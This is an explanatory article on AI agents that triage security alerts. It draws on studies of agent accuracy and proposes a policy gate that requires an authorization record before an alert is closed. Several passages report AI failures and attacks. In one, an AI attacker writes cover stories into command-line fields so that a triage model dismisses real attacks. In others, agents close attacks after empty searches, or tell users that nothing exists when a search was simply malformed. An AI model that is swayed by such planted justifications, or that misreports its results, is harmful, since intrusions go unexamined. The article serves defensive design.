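Elastic, which sells SIEM software, runs AI agents in its own SOC. At first the agents saw little beyond the current alert, and their verdicts were correct about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the AI summaries because a wrong one took longer to read than the case took to triage by hand. In a 2026 account of the system, Elastic reports that the figure rose to 92% without a change of model, after its engineers gave the agents more context:

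- the rule's investigation guide, in which the engineers who wrote the detection rule explain how to triage its alerts;
- staff data from Workday, a personnel system, showing whether the user joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a group that Elastic considers riskier, such as the help desk;
- cases from the same rule that analysts closed in the last 30 days, with their closing reasons, summaries and comments, and the AI's verdict at the time.

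Ordinary queries collect this material because they are faster and cheaper than an agent. Three agents then run in sequence. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the past cases, reports what share of those were false or benign, and links to any case with the same activity. The Investigation Agent follows the guide, runs its own searches and reaches a verdict. The Summarizer summarizes the findings in a short comment for the analyst, who can accept the verdict with one button in Slack. The button assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes the case.

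The agents' listed inputs don't include change tickets or other approvals, but an engineer could use a rule's guide to tell the Investigation Agent to look for them.

#### What the 92% measures

Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it agrees with the analyst's closing reason. It also tells the Pattern Finder that this reason "should be seen as the truth". The agents therefore learn from analysts' past decisions, and Elastic grades them on whether they match new ones.

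Suppose an intruder with Lee's password installs a remote-support tool on one server, and an analyst closes the alert as benign because the explanation is plausible. Over the next few weeks the intruder does the same on four more servers. Each time, the agents find the earlier closures and recommend "benign", and the analyst agrees. The dashboard would show all four verdicts as correct. The 30-day limit wouldn't end the error, because each wrong closure sets a precedent for another 30 days.

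Analysts can also see the AI's verdict before they choose a reason, and the button makes agreement the quickest choice, so some of the agreement may come from analysts following the agents. Elastic reports no comparison with analysts judging the same cases without seeing the verdict. The Pattern Finder must also treat the analyst's written summary in the closure notes as true. If the button fills that field with AI text, later agents will read an earlier agent's wording as an analyst's finding.

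High agreement also proves little when most alerts are harmless, as in the supercomputing centre's figures. In Elastic's example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts, an agent that dismissed everything would still agree with accurate analysts 96% of the time. The rise in agreement from 60% to 92% still helps Elastic's analysts, who can now use summaries they used to ignore. The agents got better at predicting analysts' decisions, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how many attacks both missed.

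#### Why SOCs use precedent anyway

Past cases take almost no effort to search, and every SOC that keeps case notes has them. They also contain local knowledge that nobody has written down elsewhere. For instance, the language model that kept flagging one company's nightly backups would probably have stopped if it had seen how analysts closed the earlier alerts. Most of those closures are probably right, because most alerts are harmless.

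Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tested how well past decisions carry over to later alerts at a large company. Their system writes a triage guide from analysts' decisions on 100 alerts of one kind. It revises the guide until an agent using it catches every alert in the set that the analysts escalated. The agent then applies the guide to 150 later alerts. For three of four kinds of alert, the agent caught every later alert that analysts escalated.

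The fourth kind, the closest to administrative activity, concerned programs running on computers. There the agent caught 81% of the later escalations and missed about 12 of 60. Two other methods learned from the same past decisions without having to catch every escalated alert, and they caught only 49% and 58%. The same language model caught 77% with no guide, so using past decisions in these two ways was worse than not using them.

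Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect one company's priorities and tolerance for risk "rather than a universal ground truth", so their results also measure agreement with analysts. They also note that precedents go out of date, since an internet address that once warranted escalation may be harmless after the company blocks it. REFINE therefore relearns from recent cases instead of adding to a growing list of lessons.

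Their design assumes that no attacker tampers with the past decisions. But an intruder can influence the case database without having access to it, because any intrusion that an analyst closes as harmless becomes a misleading example. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers still lack an auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into detection without "suppression drift or attacker-controlled blind spots". Suppression drift is when filters gradually hide more than anyone intended.

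The risk is greater if no person sees the alert. In a companion pipeline, Elastic gives its first agent recent cases that involve the same users, machines or addresses, and flags any that analysts marked as false positives for the same alert. If the agent returns "false positive" with high confidence, the software closes the alert, typically within a minute. A wrong precedent could then directly help close an alert.

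A more basic weakness of precedent is that it doesn't show who triggered the current alert. If 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts were harmless, a new one probably is too, but that history is the same whether Lee or an intruder triggered the new alert. A past case with the same account, server and tool is more specific, but an intruder using Lee's account would match it too. A past case is most useful when it records why the analyst closed it. If the note refers to an approval for Lee to install this tool every month until December, the analyst handling the new alert can look up that approval.

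### Normal behaviour

A behavioural baseline describes what a person, role or machine usually does. Software typically builds one from past logs and raises an alarm at a new combination, such as an account on a server it has never used, or at an amount far from the average.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that simulates two companies and gives every job its own pattern of activity. At the simulated healthcare company, a systems administrator logs in about eight times a day and takes an administrative action about every two days, while a senior doctor takes one about once a month. Creating a new account would therefore be much more unusual for the doctor. The administrator's usual login hours end at 22:00, so an installation at 02:14 would stand out, but so would a genuine emergency repair at that hour.

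The simulator also adds harmless events that resemble attacks, such as late-night sessions, logins while travelling, bulk file operations and runs of failed logins. The researchers inserted attacks into this activity using 74 scenario templates, which range from a single action to campaigns lasting several days. In one scenario, a destructive program disguised as routine maintenance is released during a genuine change window.

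They tested five designs of investigation agent, all using GPT-5.5. The agents' searches returned 89% to 97% of the attack events. But in their reports, only 61% to 72% of the indicators they attributed to the attacker, such as addresses and domains, were correct.

That precision figure doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes when closing alerts, because every scenario contains an attack and no agent had to decide whether to dismiss a harmless alert. The harmless look-alikes also may not have caused most of the errors. When the researchers tripled the number of look-alikes, precision for the design they tested fell only from 69% to 67%.

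The agents did much worse on theft by insiders. They found only 50% to 66% of the events when a departing employee downloaded large amounts of data, and 56% to 83% when an insider stole source code. The thieves in these scenarios use valid credentials and access that their jobs allow, so detecting them depends on comparing the volume, the hours or the choice of files with normal behaviour. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably make such comparisons. An intruder with Lee's password would be hard to detect for much the same reason. Elastic's flag for staff who are about to leave would help with the departing employee, provided that the employee has already resigned.

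LEGION's logs of administrative actions include a field for the approver, but it reads "approved_by: self" in both an ordinary sample entry and an attack entry. In the ordinary entry, at 01:22, someone adds an account to a radiology group. In the attack entry, at 02:11, an intruder registers a new device for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An agent could not use the field to tell these entries apart, and self-approval would prove little about whether the action was authorized.

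#### How often attacks look normal

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested baselines on their own in a simulated technology company, where they detected 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they detected 7%. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the baselines flagged about 32,000 new combinations a day, because staff constantly log in to machines they have not used before.

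Those results concern baselines used to raise alarms. A SOC that wants to close alerts because they look normal needs to know how many attacks also look normal. In Canale's simulation, the baselines missed 44% of attacks even at 317 false alarms a day. A SOC that closed alerts on the basis of normal behaviour alone could have dismissed all of those attacks.

A more specific baseline helps. Many of the data thefts in the simulation escaped the other detectors, but baselines for each account, database table and hour of the day, together with baselines for copying between systems, found 29 of 39. Versions that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 unusually large copying operations. Similarly, "Lee installs this tool on this server on the first Tuesday of each month" is stronger evidence than "Lee often works at night".

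Some systems close alerts on much less evidence. In its companion pipeline, Elastic runs up to 16 database queries on certain alerts before any AI agent sees them. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same internet address in the past 24 hours, and the software closes the alert if it finds one. The published query compares only the address, not the user. In an office where everyone shares an address, a colleague's ordinary login could lead the software to close an alert about an intruder on Lee's laptop. Elastic limits this risk by running such checks only for rules that its engineers have tagged for them.

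Adding a language model doesn't remove the problem. Canale gave models the alerts along with records of devices, services and software builds. The models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected.

### The user's own word

Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes an early system, built by the company's security team, for asking staff directly about suspicious actions. A bot messages the employee within moments of the action and names the command and the server. If the employee types "acknowledge", the bot sends a confirmation request to their phone, and confirming it closes the alert. If the employee denies the action or doesn't respond within a few minutes, the alert goes to the security team. Alerts for some actions go to the team whatever the employee answers.

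Dropbox released its own version about a year later. *Meet Securitybot* describes a bot that asks employees whether they took a flagged action and why, and protects the answer with a second authentication factor. The security team sees denials immediately and reviews the other answers in hourly or daily batches, so a "yes" does not necessarily end human review.

Elastic has used a simpler system. An employee who clicks "YES: This Was Me" can add an explanation, and the software closes the case as "No Impact". Elastic does not mention a second factor in its account.

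AI agents now also hold these conversations. Dropzone AI's *AI Interviewer* describes an agent that completes its investigation, then proposes questions for the user. Depending on the customer's rules, the interview starts automatically or waits for approval. The agent uses the answers in its final conclusion, and a log records any change. Dropzone AI's *Communicators* gives the example of logins from two distant places in a short time. These may mean a stolen password or only a virtual private network, and the agent can ask the person which it was.

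#### What a second factor adds

A chat reply proves only that somebody used the chat account. Okta's *Considerations and best practices for integrating Slack and Microsoft Teams*, written for companies that handle access requests in chat, warns that chat applications often have relaxed login rules and that an intruder could use a compromised session. Okta does not allow staff to request or approve its administrator roles through chat.

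A prompt on a separate phone stops an intruder who has stolen only Lee's password or chat session. It is less reliable in several other situations:

- Lee may approve the prompt by reflex. One LEGION scenario is an "MFA fatigue" attack, in which an intruder sends dozens of prompts until the victim accepts one. A bot that sends Lee prompts every day could encourage the same habit.
- The intruder may have registered a phone. Elastic's own example of a good question for staff is whether they registered a new MFA device, which is what the intruder did in LEGION's sample entry. If the bot sends its prompt to the new device, the intruder can approve it. The bot should use a device that Lee registered well before the event.
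- Lee may confirm the wrong activity. If Lee was working on DB-07 while malware on Lee's laptop installed the tool, a vague question about "activity on DB-07" would get an honest but misleading "yes". Slack's practice of naming the exact command reduces this risk.
- An earlier answer may cover a later intrusion. Dropbox lets most alerts "snooze" after an employee answers, on the assumption that several uses of an administrator command in the same context come from the same person. An intruder who takes over during the snooze avoids the question.

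A "no" from Lee is more informative than a "yes", because an intruder answering as Lee would gain nothing by denying the action. Lee might wrongly deny it after forgetting it, or because a coding agent ran the command, but that mistake would only waste some of an analyst's time.

#### Why an admission is not an approval

Suppose Lee authenticates with a second factor and truthfully answers, "Yes, I installed it so the vendor could connect." The SOC now has good evidence of who acted and a reason it can test against the fault logs, but it still has no record of approval. Under Elastic's arrangement, Lee's click would close the case as "No Impact" even if the organization had banned the tool. A dishonest employee would pass the check every time, because the person confirming the action did perform it.

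A better second question is "Who approved this?", because the answer gives the SOC somebody to contact. Exaforce's *Agentic AI SOC platform* describes agents that message managers as well as users to confirm activity and intent. A manager's reply can establish approval if that manager has authority over the server and agreed before the work began. A manager who says only that Lee "often does that sort of thing" has described normal behaviour, which doesn't establish approval.

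Users can also volunteer claims by writing them where an agent will read them. Canale had an AI attacker write text into fields that an intruder could control, such as a command line or a stated justification, and try again after each failure. The text that worked was usually a cover story, such as a debugging tool "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SRE staff keep live services running) or a ticket number, and seldom an instruction to the model. A ticket number in a command line is useful only for looking up the ticket. A small Google model dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any such text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to dismiss 56% of the rest. The stronger Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 at the start and 17% of the others after one attempt, with no more in the next three.

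### When each can support closure

An intruder with Lee's password can produce some of the three kinds of evidence more easily than others. The shares below are invented, but they illustrate why a protected confirmation ranks first and a past case last.

| Evidence | Found in harmless alerts | Found in attacks | Odds of an attack divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirms with a second factor | 95% | 5% | 19 |
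| Activity fits the baseline | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| User confirms in chat only | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Analyst closed a similar case as benign | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |

In the earlier worked example, a matching authorization record divided the odds by 40. These figures should not be multiplied together, because the sources can fail at the same time. An intruder on Lee's laptop during Lee's usual hours might fit the baseline, answer in chat and match the past cases.

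A protected confirmation can justify closure when the only open question is who acted and staff may take the action without asking. A login from a new country is an example if the company lets people travel with their laptops. For a remote-support tool on DB-07, the confirmation shows who acted but not whether the action was authorized.

Normal behaviour can support closing an alert when the organization has already approved the routine. If it has approved a nightly backup from DB-07 to a particular storage server, an analyst can use a baseline to check that tonight's transfer has the usual account, destination, hour and size. The standing authorization justifies the closure, and the baseline helps to show that the transfer falls within it. Without that authorization, a familiar pattern justifies lowering the alert's priority but not closing it.

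A past case can support closing an alert if it leads to an authorization that is still in force and covers the new event. A SOC that keeps closing the same alert because "we always close these" should ask the system's owner to approve the routine activity in writing, with limits and an expiry date. If the owner refuses, the earlier closures were probably wrong.

The quickest way to resolve the 02:14 installation may be to ask Lee who agreed to it. If Lee names the head of the database team, an analyst can contact that person directly, using details from the staff directory and not from Lee's message. The alert remains unresolved until the head replies. If the head confirms a phone call at 02:00 about this tool on this server, the analyst can note the confirmation in the case with the time and the name, which gives the SOC the record it was missing.

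## When a search finds nothing: an experiment on how agents close alerts

An agent that finds no authorization for Lee's installation should leave the alert unresolved, but language models often close alerts because a search found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues measured how often this happened in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which five common agent designs and their own improved system investigated the same 1,247 alerts.

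### The test and the five designs

The benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded company logs through Wazuh, a working SIEM. An attacker was active during those days, and notes supplied with the logs mark which events belonged to the attack. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attack-related and 1,022 were harmless.

An agent receives one alert and decides what else to look for. Its tools can find related alerts, look up events for a user or address, count alerts and pick out unusual patterns. Another tool matches the SIEM's identifiers to machines. No tool searches change tickets or any other approvals. The agent must then escalate or dismiss the alert, because the benchmark has no "unresolved" verdict.

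Every design used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so they differed only in how they organized the searching and reasoning.

| Design | How it works | Maximum tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches briefly and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 |
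| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its decision | 10 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks, at 40.4%. CoVe missed the most, at 70.2%, while processing more than six times as much text per alert. Only 26 of the 225 attacks were missed by all five designs. At least one design recognized each of the other 199 using the same model and tools, so most of the misses came from how the agents investigated and not from a lack of evidence. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

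### Attacks dismissed after empty searches

The agents' decisions on attack alerts depended heavily on whether any of their searches had returned a record.

| Design | Attacks dismissed when no search returned records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

Self-Consistency and CoVe also dismissed at least 88% of attacks when they found nothing. Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records. Of those alerts, 211 (18.4%) were attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample, so they were no less likely to be attacks than alerts picked at random.

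A SOC might not notice this problem in its everyday results, because the errors occurred on attacks, which are much rarer than harmless alerts. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the agents were usually right to dismiss them.

These figures show an association, and an attack that leaves few traces might be harder to recognize for other reasons. Two other results suggest that poor searching was a large part of the cause. On the 120 attack alerts where both systems retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often. Tsegai and colleagues' own system, using the same tools, retrieved at least one record for each of the 225 attack alerts.

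The agents in this test were looking for signs of an attack, such as other events from the same address. Finding none is at least weak evidence that an alert is harmless. Finding no approval, however, should make the activity more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would treat a missing approval as reassuring too.

### Self-review and the effort before closing

Asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine's review changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. CoVe's review corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while CoVe's review cut the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

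In 74 of the 95 changes Self-Refine made, the model retrieved nothing new and only reinterpreted evidence it had already seen. A SOC that asks an agent "are you sure this was authorized?" should therefore expect little benefit unless the agent also looks up new evidence.

The agents also didn't search more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though an analyst will review only the escalated alert. The average number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Part of that gap is natural, since an agent that finds traces of an attack has a reason to escalate. But none of the five designs required a fuller search before closing an alert.

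### How AIDA divides the work

The system that Tsegai and colleagues built to fix these problems is AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis. It gives the language model three separate roles, the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge. An investigation runs as follows:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and writes the result to a shared ledger. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
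3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, a stated verdict of "attack" or "harmless" that cites entries in the ledger. If it has used all its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
4. The Adversary looks for evidence that contradicts the thesis, or for missing evidence that could change it. It sees the alert, the thesis and the ledger's evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning.
5. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either gives a final verdict or names what is missing and starts another round.

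The ledger is append-only, so new entries never replace old ones. If the verdict changes, an analyst can see the original thesis, the challenge to it and the evidence available at each point. The committed thesis also gives the Adversary a fixed claim to test, and separating the two roles keeps the Adversary from simply following the Strategist's reasoning.

To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss it, the Judge needs either affirmative evidence that the activity is benign or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. After the third round, it must choose one of the two verdicts, even if the evidence is weak.

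The Judge's actual instructions describe the second ground for dismissal differently. The Judge may dismiss an alert if the alert itself shows no attacker tools, reconnaissance or anomalous behaviour, but not solely because it found no related threats. An agent that followed these instructions could close an alert because it looked ordinary, without searching very thoroughly.

### What AIDA achieved and what it cost

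AIDA missed seven of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier designs. Only about 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless, so nearly all of the extra work was worthwhile. Those 12 made up 1.2% of the harmless alerts in the test. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would receive about 117 needless escalations daily.

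Each alert took AIDA 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, roughly the same as CoVe. At 10,000 alerts, that comes to about $1,090 a day, compared with $160 for the cheapest of the five designs. AIDA also made more tool calls before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27).

Tsegai and colleagues removed the roles in turn to find out which mattered, and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. They compared the versions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.

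| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three roles | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Only one of the three differences from the full system was statistically significant. Removing the Judge, which left the Adversary with the final decision, lowered F1 by 0.057 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.131). The test therefore supports having a separate Judge, but it doesn't show that the Adversary helps or that the full system is better than the Strategist alone.

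The review stages also don't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never overturned the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack. It also never used its power to ask for a second round and demand missing evidence.

The low miss rate must therefore have come mainly from the Strategist. Its instructions describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tell it to try other search terms and time windows when a search returns little. They also state that a scanning alert may itself contain the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions for AIDA's roles using 170 other alerts from the same recording, but don't report testing the five earlier designs with similar advice. Some of AIDA's advantage may therefore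 come from this advice rather than the division into roles.

The results were similar on a second recording with different attacks, where AIDA missed one of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms in 337 alerts. Changing the model affected the results much more. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's score on the 300 alerts, but four other downloadable models had F1 scores between 0.098 and 0.777.

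### Why a low miss rate says little about authorization

In one investigation, AIDA closed an alert without any approval. Someone had logged in to rebecca.blake's mailbox seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist judged this to be an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge dismissed the alert because it saw no concrete evidence of an attack and considered the login history complete enough.

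The verdict was correct, but the investigation never established who had logged in. An intruder with the password could have left the same seven entries from the same internal machine. This risk may be acceptable for a mailbox, since a company has already authorized its employees to read their own mail.

It is harder to accept for DB-07. If an intruder used Lee's password on Lee's laptop to install the remote-support tool, a complete search of the login history would again show no failed attempts and no outside address. The alert would also contain no obvious attacker software. A Judge might find an installation at 02:14 anomalous and escalate it. But the dismissal rule would also let the Judge close the alert, and no step would require it to ask whether anyone had approved the work.

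The alerts in the test also had little to do with administration. Apart from website scans, the attacks triggered only three alerts about scans of other services and two about privilege escalation using sudo, a Linux command for running programs with administrator rights. AIDA missed all three service scans and one of the two sudo alerts. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but these results give no reason to expect a 3.1% miss rate on attacks that resemble administration.

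The harmless alerts had little to do with administrative work either. All but 16 of the 1,022 concerned mail logins, encrypted connections, antivirus updates or generic network warnings. The test therefore can't show how often AIDA would escalate ordinary maintenance.

Three of the attack alerts were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. As with Lee and an intruder using Lee's password, only information from outside the alert could distinguish the attacks from the harmless activity.

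Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous until someone establishes whether the organization expected them. They suggest giving the Executor access to account roles, asset purposes, approved maintenance and change records. That would let the Strategist find Lee's ticket if one existed. If none did, the Judge could still dismiss the alert unless the closure rule required a record.

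### Three meanings of an empty result

Suppose an agent can search change tickets, looks for one that covers DB-07 at 02:14, and gets an empty list. This could mean any of three things:

- **No record exists.** Nobody filed a ticket for the installation.
- **The search was wrong.** A ticket exists, but it lists the server as "customer-db-prod", or the agent searched the wrong hours.
- **The source was unavailable.** The ticketing system was down, had archived the ticket, or hides the database team's tickets from the agent's account.

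The difference matters because an empty result is less informative when the search can miss records. In the earlier worked example, finding no matching record raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 4.7%, but that assumes the search finds every record that exists. If it finds only half of them, the chance rises to just 1.6%. If the source is down and returns an empty list for every query, the agent learns nothing and the chance stays at 1%.

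AIDA's Executor records a failed search separately from one that found nothing. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a similar scheme with four labels for a lookup: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale (out of date). If any required item is not resolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person. Song presents this as a design method and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

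Under Song's method, an empty match doesn't prove that no record exists unless the source is complete enough. A ticketing system could support that conclusion if it holds every change to the databases, but not if it holds only the larger ones. Song also recommends checking what the deployed agent's account can read. An engineer with wider permissions might test the search, see the database team's tickets and wrongly assume that the agent can see them too.

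#### When the search was wrong

AIDA's only miss on the second recording came from a badly chosen search that looked like a successful one. The attacker had tried many web addresses in turn, and the Strategist searched for one that appeared only once. The search found nothing except the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge detected that it was too narrow.

Sometimes a search tool processes a query incorrectly but reports no error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial data services that AI agents use. In one service, a search for people with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned none. They then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 language models. In 94 runs that ended with an empty response, the models tried a different term only 11 times and never recovered the right results. In 41% of the runs, they reported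 to the user that nothing existed.

These services were not ticketing systems, and the researchers have ties to the company whose platform they used to reach the services. Still, an agent could make the same mistake by searching for "DB07" when the tickets use "DB-07". When Li and colleagues put the permitted values in the tool's machine-readable description, failures on the worst field fell from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. A ticket tool could similarly accept only server names from the asset inventory and return an error for anything else.

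They also suggest repeating an empty search without the filter. If the agent removes the server name and finds 40 tickets for that night, it can check whether one describes DB-07 under another name, but it must not treat the others as relevant. Some services ignored a filter they couldn't read and returned everything, so even in a filtered search the agent has to confirm that any ticket it relies on covers DB-07.

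#### When the source was unavailable

Agents can recognize an outage most easily when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so in only 58.8% when a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so some of those detections may have been general suspicion. If a ticket tool returns an empty list during an outage instead of an error, agents can easily miss the failure.

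Records can also be missing when the system is working normally. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 intrusions and tested whether agents could investigate them with some of the logs removed. In their controlled study, the full logs contained enough evidence to establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions. This fell to 65.3% when the logs covered only the last few hours, and to 37.3% when only network logs remained.

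Wang and colleagues warn agents in the instructions that a lookup with no results "does not establish a false positive", because the available logs may not include the original record. One agent that had only network logs handled this well. When its lookups for two alerts from individual machines returned nothing, it didn't invent an account of what had happened there. It followed a third alert through the network logs and supported six of the seven attack actions provable from those logs.

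In another case, an agent without network logs queried a web log that wasn't available. The logs it did have contained records identifying which program had created a suspicious file, but it never retrieved them. All the agents received the warning, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much it helps.

For DB-07, an agent could separate the three meanings with a few extra searches:

| Meaning | What would point to it | Next step |
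|---|---|---|
| No record exists | The agent can find other tickets for DB-07, and the company requires one for this kind of work | Ask the server's owner whether anyone approved the installation |
| The search was wrong | A broader search finds the ticket under another server name or time | Correct the search and compare the ticket with the event |
| The source was unavailable | The tool reports an error, or a search for a ticket known to exist also returns nothing | Report the fault, then try again or ask the owner |

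The alert stays unresolved until one of these steps produces an answer.

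## Building the authorization requirement into an investigation agent

If its instructions allow it, an agent can search every record correctly and still close Lee's alert without an approval. A safer approach is to have the model submit a closure request, which ordinary software rejects unless it cites a record that covers the event. In the design below, the parts with a named source come from published systems. The rest, including the policy table and the way the parts fit together, is a proposal, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

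### The policy table

Demanding a ticket for every alert would be pointless, since nobody files one for an antivirus update. The SOC and the owners of the systems therefore agree on a table that states what each kind of activity needs before an agent may close an alert about it. For Lee's company it might begin like this:

| Activity | Authorization needed | Record that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a remote-support tool on a server | Specific | A change ticket |
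| Creating an administrator account | Specific | A ticket that names the new account |
| Switching off logging or security software | Specific | A change ticket |
| Opening a remote session to a server | Standing | An entry listing the team, its servers and its tools |
| Running a nightly backup or vulnerability scan | Standing | An entry listing the machine, targets and schedule |
| Restarting a failed service | Standing | The emergency-repair rule, a page, and a manager's report within a day |
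| Logging in from a new country | Neither | None |
| Updating antivirus software | Neither | None |

In the "neither" case, the agent still investigates the alert as usual. For the foreign login, it might ask for a confirmation protected by a second factor.

Code should choose the table row, using the detection rule and the machine's entry in the asset inventory. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis, describes a triage agent that an Italian security company tried on real alerts. In that agent, the model makes the equivalent choice by sorting each alert into one of nine workflows. This does little harm when the workflow only suggests what to look up, but here a model could classify Lee's installation as a "software update" and bypass the authorization requirement. Administrative activity that fits no row should go to an analyst, because a lenient default would let an intruder avoid the requirement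 by doing something the table doesn't cover.

### Lookups and the citation

The agent needs to look up changes for a machine and period, a single ticket by number, standing authorizations, the inventory entry and the on-call rota. These lookups should be read-only, so that a confused or manipulated agent cannot create the approval it is looking for. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system with such a fixed set of lookups, including one for change tickets. Each result should have a status of "found", "empty" or "failed", as in AIDA's ledger.

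To close an alert, the agent submits one record's identifier rather than a summary of the record, because a model can misread a ticket or invent one. In Liu and Wang's tests, two mid-sized models working without the system's help gave invalid evidence in 22% and 31% of their citations. The software uses the identifier to fetch a fresh copy from the ticketing system, which also catches a ticket cancelled after the agent first read it.

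The agent needs a limit on lookups because some models never stop requesting them. In the same tests, one small model requested another lookup in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when none was left to run. When an alert reaches the limit, the agent marks it unresolved.

### What code checks and what the model judges

Code runs the match test for change tickets. The software uses a model only when the ticket describes the work in sentences, to determine whether the text permits the action. The model returns "covered", "not covered" or "unclear", along with a quote of the sentence it relied on. Code then confirms that the quoted sentence appears in the version of the ticket that the manager approved.

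The agent should check whether a ticket authorizes an event in a separate model call that contains only the ticket's approved text and a plain description of the event. A model that has just written several paragraphs about a vendor helping with a failed upgrade is less likely to read the ticket strictly. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* reports a similar change for a different reason. The company's first agent ran on a single 300-word prompt and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, but its behaviour became much more predictable once the engineers made that questioning a separate step with a fixed output format.

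### The gate

The last component decides whether the closure goes through. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor that sits outside an AI agent and checks each action before it runs. One of their example rules blocks a protected action if there is no approval for it, and the monitor can also run in a mode that denies everything no rule has explicitly allowed. They wrote it for actions such as sending email or calling a protected service. Applying it to triage means treating "close this alert" as the protected action:

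```
close_request(alert, record_id):
    level = policy_level(alert.rule, alert.machine)

    if level is "not listed":   return "send to analyst"
    if level is "neither":      return ordinary_closure_rule(alert)
    if a ban, rejection or denial applies to the activity:
                                return "contradicted"
    if record_id is missing:    return "unresolved"

    record = fetch_from_source(record_id)
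    if the fetch failed, or the record is weaker than level:
                                return "unresolved"

    for each event in alert:
        facts = compare actor, target, time and approval state
        scope = look up the action in the record's list;
                if the record has no list, ask the model
        if any fact is not true, or scope is not "covered":
                                return "unresolved"

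    if the record sets conditions that nobody has met yet:
                                return "unresolved"
    return "authorized"
```

The loop matters because one alert often covers several events. A ticket for one new account must not close an alert about three.

In Palumbo and colleagues' system, anything the monitor cannot establish counts as false. An outage of the ticketing system would therefore block closures, which is the safer way to fail. As the researchers acknowledge, the monitor is only as good as the facts it receives, so a forged approval would pass.

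The gate applies only to closing alerts. The model may escalate an alert at any time without a citation, and an alert that shows signs of an attack should go to an analyst even if the activity fully matches authorization records.

When the gate refuses, it returns the reason to the model, as HESP does with a verdict that lacks support. The model can then look for another ticket, but it should get only two or three attempts, because a model that keeps submitting tickets may eventually find one that the scope check wrongly accepts.

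### Three outcomes and what follows each

| Outcome | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | One record in force covers every event in the alert | The software closes the alert and stores the record's number, its version and the result of each check |
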